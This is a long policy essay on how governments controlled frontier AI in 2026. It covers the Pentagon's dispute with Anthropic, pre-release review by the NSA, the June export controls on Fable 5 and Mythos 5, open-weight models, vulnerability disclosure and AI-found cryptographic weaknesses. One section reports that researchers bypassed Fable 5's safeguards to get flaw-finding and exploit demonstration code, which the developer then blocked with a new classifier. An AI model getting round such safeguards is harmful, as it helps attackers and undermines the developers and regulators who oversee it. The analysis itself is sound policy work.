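A developer can also sell a model but limit how the buyer uses it. In 2024 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans".

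In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. These dates come from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

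President Trump and Hegseth also ordered every federal agency, not only the military, to permanently stop using Anthropic's products. They banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The government had relied on two different legal powers, so Anthropic challenged it in both San Francisco and Washington, with conflicting results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March. In the summer she found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, and described the record behind the government's actions as "slim".

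In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September it ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

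On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

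The Pentagon's supporters argue that elected officials should decide how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute says a company can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The appeals court relied more on the risk of tampering. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

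Anthropic says it kept its limits because its products could otherwise serve mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In its petition, it argues that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that the secretary did not give it the notice and chance to reply that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the Pentagon's label "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing.

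The Pentagon has a good case for buying from someone else. A commander needs to know in advance what a system will do, and it is reasonable to worry about a supplier's objections. But the department could have acted on that worry by ending the contract. Instead it used a statute that Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls rarely used. The "black box" argument is also too broad, since it applies equally to frontier models from suppliers that accept "any lawful use". And the NSA, which is part of the defence department, was reportedly using Mythos while the department was calling its maker a risk.

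Neither of Anthropic's two prohibitions mentions breaking into foreign networks. The September ruling suggests that the Pentagon could apply the same label to a developer that tried to forbid it. Developers that depend on government contracts may now hesitate to set such limits.

### Review before release

The executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to let the government examine their strongest models early, for up to 30 days. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

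The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the NSA the central role. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities and after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the tests and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer can work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

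The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to those other trusted partners. The public could therefore wait considerably longer than a month, and the government would have the model before nearly all the defenders. Some reports, including ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), instead described the review as taking place before a model's public release.

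That makes the choice of reviewer important. Testing a model's cyber abilities requires people who understand attacks, and the NSA has that expertise. But the agency also spies on foreign networks, so it could benefit from a month of private access to a model that finds unknown flaws. The order calls for rules on use and confidentiality, and a developer could insist that the agency use the model only for testing during the review. A published rule requiring this would be better, because a developer negotiating alone with the NSA is in a weak position.

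The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This addresses a weakness of Project Glasswing, but not the shortage of staff to install patches.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the scheme "voluntary in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), and another firm, HSF Kramer, asks in *License to model* (2026) how voluntary it is after the export controls that followed ten days later. Developers have cooperated since. On 26 June a second developer announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Four days later Anthropic promised to expand officials' early access to its models and their safeguards, provide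 staff to work alongside government testers, and supply computing power for government research.

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Clayton, like the NSA's director, is responsible for agencies that want to use these models. Intelligence officials currently have a large say in deciding which models are too dangerous to release, though bills before Congress would give more of that work to a civilian regulator.

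### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

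By 24 June, parts of the NSA had also lost access to Mythos 5, which the government had restricted in the name of national security. DiMolfetta attributed the loss to White House limits, but the supply-chain dispute was under way at the time, so the exact cause is unclear.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 at first returned only for a set of US organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

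The first letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, had found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

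Anthropic described something much less serious. It said the technique led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested, even its small, older Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the controls. One researcher who had seen the findings said the Amazon team had asked Fable 5 the questions that normal defenders would ask, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

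The government's worry was still reasonable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model and differ only in their safeguards. If someone found a bypass that worked for every kind of request, the public would in effect have Mythos 5. Anthropic itself expects people to find such bypasses eventually, and a narrow one found within days of release could have been an early sign that a universal one was coming.

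But the Amazon report was weak evidence for withdrawing the model worldwide. If older models could do everything it described, the withdrawal took very little away from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in finding that they could, but it named the models it had used, so outsiders could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the testing centre inside the same Commerce Department, considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

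Nationality was also a poor way to separate dangerous users from safe ones. Under the letter, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a French hospital's security team could not.

There is also reason to suspect the government's motive. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Neither fact shows that the controls were a punishment, and Amazon had no obvious reason to harm a company it had invested in. Published criteria would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

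The pressure led Anthropic to train a new classifier. The company says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also stops more harmless coding requests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce".

### Is using a model an export?

American export law covers technology as well as goods. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

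The letter to Anthropic cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is a strange basis for a rule that also covered people with no apparent link to those services, such as a Canadian accountant.

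The main legal question is whether a company exports a model when it lets a foreigner use it. Sending someone the weights is probably an export, but an ordinary user receives only the model's output. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was generally not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law does not already cover it.

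The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that some answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if the safeguards could not block them.

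The law therefore gives the government fairly good grounds to control who handles the weights, but weak grounds to cut off ordinary users. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The weak legal grounds made no difference in the short run, because Anthropic disabled the models within hours. A large developer has too much else at stake with the government to ignore an order while it waits for a court to rule.

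### Open-weight models

No government could have withdrawn the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 once people had downloaded it in July.

In the same month, reports that the US government was considering restricting Chinese open-weight models set off a lobbying fight, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe. A letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies asked the government to base safeguards on a model's abilities, users and deployment rather than on whether its weights are public. Two days later, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as their attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for the opposite position. Each side had money at stake, since many start-ups build on open-weight models, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with those models.

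A ban on using these models in the United States would mostly affect people who obey it. Criminals and foreign armed forces would keep their copies, while American defenders would lose a cheap tool and a way to test their systems against the models attackers use. The case for keeping Chinese-run services out of government and critical infrastructure is better, because an operator in China could read the data or change the model. The founders accept that distinction in their letter.

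Controls on the companies that host models are more promising. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so most users will rent access from a hosting company. These companies could verify their customers' identities, keep records and limit suspicious use. This would stop some low-skilled criminals, but not a state with its own data centre or a gang that rents from a careless host abroad. Models will also probably need less hardware as engineers make them more efficient.

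Testing before release therefore matters even more for open-weight models than for closed ones, whose developers can correct mistakes after release, as Anthropic did with its new classifier. The American review could cover an American company's open-weight model if the company agreed, but it gives Washington no influence over Moonshot. China could restrict its own companies' releases, and might do so if someone used a Chinese model against Chinese targets.

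The history of controls on software that anyone can copy is discouraging. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, but by 2000 it had largely given up because the knowledge had spread through research papers and free software. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that such controls fail slowly, and that delaying the spread of a capability matters while AI is improving quickly. Their argument fits closed models better, because the delay ends when an open-weight model is released.

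### What the withdrawal meant for allies

Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 without warning and usually without any right to compensation. Customers who had bought it through large cloud companies were cut off too, because the order applied to Anthropic. The French president said that Europe could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that a measure meant to stop attackers had hurt defenders.

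Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that this was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That is probably right, since Americans also lost access. But a hospital that relies on a model is equally exposed whether the cutoff is deliberate or a side effect, and allied governments now know that Washington can cut off access in an afternoon.

Britain shows how hard it would be to become independent. It has strong AI researchers and one of the world's best testing institutes, but no frontier developer of its own, since Google's parent company owns DeepMind. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only the United States and China are on a credible path to their own frontier models, and that smaller states would waste money by trying to build them.

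### Remedies for states without frontier developers

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mix of cheaper measures. The June withdrawal is a rough test of each, although the next withdrawal could be different.

| Remedy | Cost | Effect in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use several suppliers | Extra contracts and testing | Would have worked, even with American suppliers |
| Store open weights and the computers to run them | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Would have worked, with weaker models |
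| Negotiate guaranteed access | Mainly diplomatic concessions | Only if Washington had kept its word |
| Improve basic security | Varies | The withdrawal would have mattered less |

Using several suppliers is the easiest remedy. In June the government restricted only two models, so a company could have switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to an older Claude. A wider order could cover every American developer, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski prefer suppliers in different countries. In practice those countries are the United States and China, and few Western governments would let a Chinese company run a model for their power grid.

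For sensitive systems, stored weights are therefore the better backup, because no foreign government can switch them off. Using them requires enough computing power and staff who have practised the changeover, which Woodward and Rogoyski rightly insist on testing regularly. They also admit that the backup will be weaker. It should be good enough for sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first, but Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at developing exploits. Defenders who need to know what those models would find still need access to one of them.

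That leaves guarantees, which are worth having but hard to trust. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and some form of remedy. They also point out that Europe, despite decades of alliance with the United States, built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because the United States could deny others the use of GPS. A president who believes that a model endangers the country won't let a promise to consult allies delay restrictions for long.

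A narrower promise would be easier to keep. The United States could agree in advance that any restriction will automatically exempt named cyber defence agencies and operators of critical infrastructure in allied countries. The letter of 26 June shows that such exemptions are practical, but officials took two weeks to write one, and the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. Allies have some bargaining power because the Netherlands is home to ASML, the leading maker of the machines that produce advanced chips, and American developers earn a growing share of their income abroad.

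Basic security is the first priority for countries with little money. Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent on it almost certainly protects more than a pound spent on training models, which is consistent with the National Cyber Security Centre's experience of AI-assisted attacks. A water company that has changed its default passwords and installed patches keeps that protection whatever the US government decides about who may use the most capable models.

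## Who decides what happens to the weaknesses AI finds?

Whoever finds a flaw is the first to decide what to do about it. A company can report it to the software's maker, a government, or both. When a US agency learns of an unknown flaw, a committee of government departments usually decides in secret whether to have it fixed or keep it for spying and attacks. AI weakens the case for keeping flaws, because other people with similar models may soon find the same ones. In December 2026, two AI companies confirmed telling the US government about weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Neither the companies nor the government would say which encryption was affected.

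### Fix it or keep it

Suppose an intelligence agency finds a zero-day in a router used by both its own country's hospitals and a rival's foreign ministry. A patch would protect both. If the agency keeps quiet, it can use the flaw to read the ministry's messages, but the hospitals stay exposed to anyone else who finds it.

The agency can also compromise between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret. It can tell network owners how to protect themselves without saying why, inform allies in secret, or use the flaw against only a few targets. These options protect fewer people than a patch does, and even a vague warning can show an adversary where to look.

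### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government makes this decision through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" are the interests each department has at stake). The process was secret for years. The White House published a charter in November 2017 that put the National Security Council in charge, as Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process* reported.

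Ten bodies sit on the review board: the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the budget office, the CIA and the office of the director of national intelligence. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Department of Defense, and the NSA also runs the secretariat. Under the charter, a case goes through these steps:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw sends it to the secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
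2. The secretariat tells the other members within one working day. They have five working days to say whether they have an interest and whether they agree.
3. If they disagree, their experts have seven working days to look for a consensus.
4. If that fails, the board decides, by majority vote if necessary. It normally meets once a month, and a department that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
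5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to inform the maker within seven working days. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders every year.

The board weighs four sets of interests. The defensive ones include how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do and whether users will install a patch. The board weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work and military operations. It also considers the effects on American companies and on relations with other countries.

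The exclusions may matter more than the criteria. Agreements with foreign partners or suppliers can keep a flaw out of the process, as can "sensitive operations", and the details are in a classified annex. The agency reports excluded flaws to the board's chair, but the other members learn only how many there are. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a dead gunman's iPhone, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. An agency that rents an AI tool for finding flaws could sign a contract that also leaves them out.

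The 2017 charter still seems to be the main public account of the process. It is a policy rather than a law, so a president can change it without Congress. Congress does require an annual report, and the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had considered in earlier years. It did not publish the number it kept secret, so outsiders can't judge how often it chooses secrecy over disclosure. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a post by a privacy and security specialist, describes the scales as "tilted". On paper, the departments that mainly defend or regulate could outvote those that spy. But the intelligence agencies and the military usually know the most about a flaw, and they are the ones who submit it for review.

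Britain has a similar process, which GCHQ made public in 2018. Experts from the intelligence agencies try to agree first, and harder cases go to a board with members from other departments. GCHQ says its default is to disclose flaws and that it reviews each one it keeps secret at least once a year. The head of the NCSC oversees the process, which gives the defenders a stronger position than the American charter does, although the NCSC is part of GCHQ. The process excludes flaws that a foreign partner has already reviewed.

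### The flaw that got out

The best-known case against keeping flaws secret is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for the part of Windows that shares files between computers. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years. One former employee told the Washington Post that it was like "fishing with dynamite", so the intelligence it brought in was probably valuable.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who they were. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft once it realised that EternalBlue might be among the stolen tools, and Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. Two attacks followed:

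| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 |
| Western governments blamed | North Korea | Russian military intelligence |
| How it got in | Searched the internet for unpatched machines | An update to Ukrainian tax software |
| Effect | Locked files and demanded a ransom | Destroyed data while posing as ransomware |
| Estimated losses | $4 billion to $8 billion | $10 billion |

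WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. English hospitals and GP practices cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine but spread to multinational companies, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck.

The NSA does not deserve all the blame for these losses. WannaCry's victims could have installed a patch that was two months old. NotPetya also stole passwords from infected machines, which let it spread to computers that had the patch. But if the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, far fewer machines would have been vulnerable in 2017. The agency's decision to keep the flaw secret also relied on keeping the exploit secure, which it failed to do.

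### How long does a flaw stay secret?

The case for keeping a flaw secret is strongest when nobody else is likely to find it. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure that likelihood and got quite different answers.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group. It estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year, and that an exploit and its flaw survive for 6.9 years on average. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined about 4,300 flaws, mostly from the records of browser and phone software, and found that someone else rediscovered 15 to 20% of them within a year.

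The rediscovery rate for government stockpiles could be higher or lower than either estimate. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if someone made the flaw public, so they would miss a foreign spy agency that found it and kept quiet. Many researchers search popular browsers with similar tools, so flaws there are probably rediscovered more often than the obscure ones a spy agency might prefer.

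If a flaw has the same chance *r* of rediscovery every year, the probability that it is still secret after *n* years is (1 − *r*)^*n*:

| Rediscovered per year | Still secret after two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, close to the RAND estimate | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 15%, the lower estimate in *Taking Stock* | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 20%, the higher estimate in *Taking Stock* | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 50%, an assumption about a world with capable AI | 0.25 | 0.03 |

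Nobody has measured the 50% rate. It only shows how much the answer depends on the speed at which others search.

Even if the chance that others rediscover a given flaw is only 6% a year, an agency that holds many flaws will probably lose the secrecy of at least one. With ten flaws and independent risks, the chance that others find at least one within two years is 1 − 0.94^20, or about 71%, compared with 12% for a single flaw. Theft adds to the risk. A hypothetical 5% yearly chance of a leak would lower the probability that a single flaw stays secret for two years from 0.88 to 0.80. EternalBlue seems to have gone undiscovered by others for years before thieves obtained it.

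### How AI changes the calculation

AI probably raises the rate at which different people independently find the same flaw, because it makes searching cheaper and many people run the same few models on the same popular programs. This applies most to flaws that public models can find. A flaw that only an unreleased model can find may stay secret for some months longer, until an open-weight model can find it too.

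AI also makes a flaw easier to replace. An agency that can find another way into the foreign ministry's router next month gives up less by reporting the flaw it already knows about. But AI also helps attackers exploit a disclosed flaw faster, which makes disclosure more dangerous for anyone who patches late. That is a reason to prepare the patch before announcing the flaw, but not a good reason to leave everyone exposed for years.

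The committee may not be able to review every flaw that AI finds. If an agency used a model like Mythos and found 1,000 flaws in a year, a committee that meets monthly would have about 83 to consider at each meeting. Members would have to rely on the agency's recommendation or on a general rule. A sensible rule would be to report every flaw that a publicly available model can find, unless an agency shows why that flaw should be an exception. The committee could then spend its time on the few flaws that matter most.

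In its proposals on AI and vulnerabilities, the security company Rapid7 has also called for updates to the process. But a larger gap is that the process covers only flaws the government knows about. Companies own the most capable models, and a company that finds a flaw decides for itself whom to tell.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Most secure internet connections depend on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if someone is listening. Its security relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. A large quantum computer would break the older methods, RSA and elliptic curves, so the US standards body, NIST, has published "post-quantum" standards based on different problems.

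On 2 December the NSA told the owners of the government's most sensitive systems to immediately speed up their move to the new standards. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. It also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and that some devices may need new hardware because their built-in cryptography cannot be updated. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and CISA said the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

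Britain confirmed the discovery a day later. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said it was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Britain had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about the missing details to the NSA. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

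On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, "have always existed", and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both will move their systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, several years early. The statement confirmed a Financial Times report from two days before, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

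Outsiders have guessed at the rest, and Soghoian collected the main guesses. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and said it had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, wrote that RSA-2048, a common form of RSA, was not broken.

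Cryptographers call encryption "broken" when an attack on it needs clearly less work than the designers intended. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack should take 2^128 steps and someone finds a way to do it in 2^100. That is about 270 million times faster, but a machine that performs a million billion steps a second would still need 40 million years. This may be why one account describes a break while *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. The real figures are secret.

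Earlier in the year, Anthropic had handled a discovery much more openly. One of its researchers, working with Mythos Preview, found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains that the company told HAWK's designers in June, gave the government and industry partners advance copies, and alerted NIST's public mailing list when it published the attack. Publication was safer because HAWK was still a proposal. Replacing cryptography that is already in use takes years, because everyone who relies on it has to switch.

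### Should the research stop?

Some weeks before the warning, the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to Faisal's summary of a New York Times report based on anonymous sources. VandeHei also reported a request but did not know whether every company had complied. According to Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026), Reuters then reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cited two people familiar with NSA plans for rules that would require security clearances for such research and give the agency a "first look" at the findings. The NSA was still considering these rules.

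On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That denial could still be consistent with a request to pause one narrow kind of research. The companies' statement mentioned restricted access to the findings but no pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, wants careful disclosure but no slowdown in research. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed. She also argues that a pause would not stop adversaries from making mathematical discoveries, because these can't be confined to one country or a few companies. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but most of her argument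 would be just as good without that interest.

The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. A finished attack is much more useful to a thief than a hint that one exists, and the Shadow Brokers showed that even the NSA can lose its tools. A short pause while the most important systems migrate could help if adversaries are years behind, but if they are months behind, it mainly denies defenders information about how urgent the migration is.

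Two American companies separately made discoveries of this kind within months of each other. They haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses, but the timing still suggests that others are close to similar discoveries. A general pause therefore looks like a mistake. It would be better to let the research continue under strict security, but stop short of building a practical attack on systems that people still use. The companies would learn which algorithms are weak without creating a working attack, which would be the most valuable thing to steal.

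### Telling the NSA first

The NSA spies as well as defends, so a weakness in common encryption could help it read foreign messages, including those it has already collected and stored. A "first look" at new findings would give the agency more time to use a weakness before other countries change their systems. The December warning does not protect messages that someone has already copied.

The NSA's history gives reasons for both suspicion and trust. In 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST soon withdrew its support for a random number generator that experts believed contained a backdoor. In the 1970s, however, the NSA and IBM knew of a code-breaking method that academics published only around 1990, and IBM designed the government's encryption standard to resist it. Soghoian asks whether the agency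 already knew of the weaknesses that AI has now found. Only people with access to classified information can answer, but the 1970s episode shows that the question is reasonable.

There are good reasons to tell the agency anyway. VandeHei writes that it is the only federal body with the skills and staff to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. It protects classified networks, can judge whether an attack is practical, and can brief allies in secret. In this case it also publicly urged people to abandon the affected encryption, sooner than the companies had expected. It would have been unlikely to do so if it had wanted only to exploit the weaknesses.

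But companies can tell the NSA about a weakness without telling it alone or letting it decide what everyone else hears. The companies also informed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body within NIST. NIST has nevertheless said very little. Its one statement promised a faster timetable for retiring the older standards but named no algorithms. Soghoian wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk, and he wants NIST to speak for the government.

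That would be an improvement, and companies could go further without waiting for Congress. They could tell NIST and the NSA at the same time, set a date for naming the affected algorithms, and make the NSA agree not to use the findings before then. Outsiders could not easily check whether the NSA kept its promise, so the date matters most. It would need to leave time for critical systems to migrate, and companies should have to publish their reasons for any extension. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process offers little reassurance, because its charter makes the NSA responsible for submitting flaws in any cryptography the agency has approved.

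### More reports than anyone can fix

For ordinary software, companies can avoid this conflict by going straight to the maintainers, the people who look after a program and fix its flaws. But maintainers can't keep up. Mythos found thousands of zero-days, and more than 99% of them had no patch at the time of disclosure, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure. Project Glasswing came with $100 million in credits for using the model but only $4 million for open-source security, even though open-source maintainers look after much of the code. Partners can spend the credits on writing patches as well as finding flaws.

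Many maintainers of open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse, are volunteers. Suppose a small team can check and fix 20 reports a month but receives 50. After a year, 360 reports would be waiting. If each report came with a tested patch that halved the work, the team could handle 40 a month, and the queue would still grow by 120 reports a year.

Some reports are also of little value. A CISA official told a conference in April that AI tools were finding valid flaws but "perhaps" also "things with less value", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. The CVE Program, which gives each publicly known flaw an identifying number, held a forum on the problem in July. The program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record that more than 700 people from 70 countries registered.

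The security company VulnCheck found that in the first half of 2026 attackers were no more or less likely to exploit flaws found by AI than other flaws, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*. That is mildly reassuring, but if AI finds many more flaws and attackers exploit the same share, the number of exploited flaws still rises. A larger number of reports also makes it more important to sort them, since most will never matter to an attacker. Rapid7 proposes that reports show whether an AI has exploited the flaw, whether attackers could combine it with others, and whether they could reach it in practice.

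The president's new AI order created a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds (Mayer Brown, 2026), and the White House launched it six weeks later under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It is meant to coordinate how the flaws are checked, disclosed and repaired. Open-source providers are taking part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. In June *Policy Pulse* (2026) complained that the order did not explain how the flaws would reach defenders.

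The clearinghouse could spare maintainers a lot of work by removing duplicate reports and testing the rest before passing them on. It would help more if it also paid people to write patches. But the NSA's director helped set it up, and the Pentagon helps run it, so it needs a published rule that no agency may use a flaw submitted for repair. It also needs to hold as few technical details as possible, for as short a time as possible, because a central list of serious unfixed flaws would be at least as attractive to thieves as the tools the Shadow Brokers took.

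## When does cyber capability count as a catastrophic risk?

There is no agreed standard for when a model's cyber ability becomes a catastrophic risk. AI developers mostly decide for themselves, by describing a dangerous ability in advance and promising extra safeguards once a model has it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the top level of the company's scale, and two days later it released the model with tighter controls. Laws in California and Europe require large developers to publish such plans but let them decide most of the content.

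### How a capability threshold works

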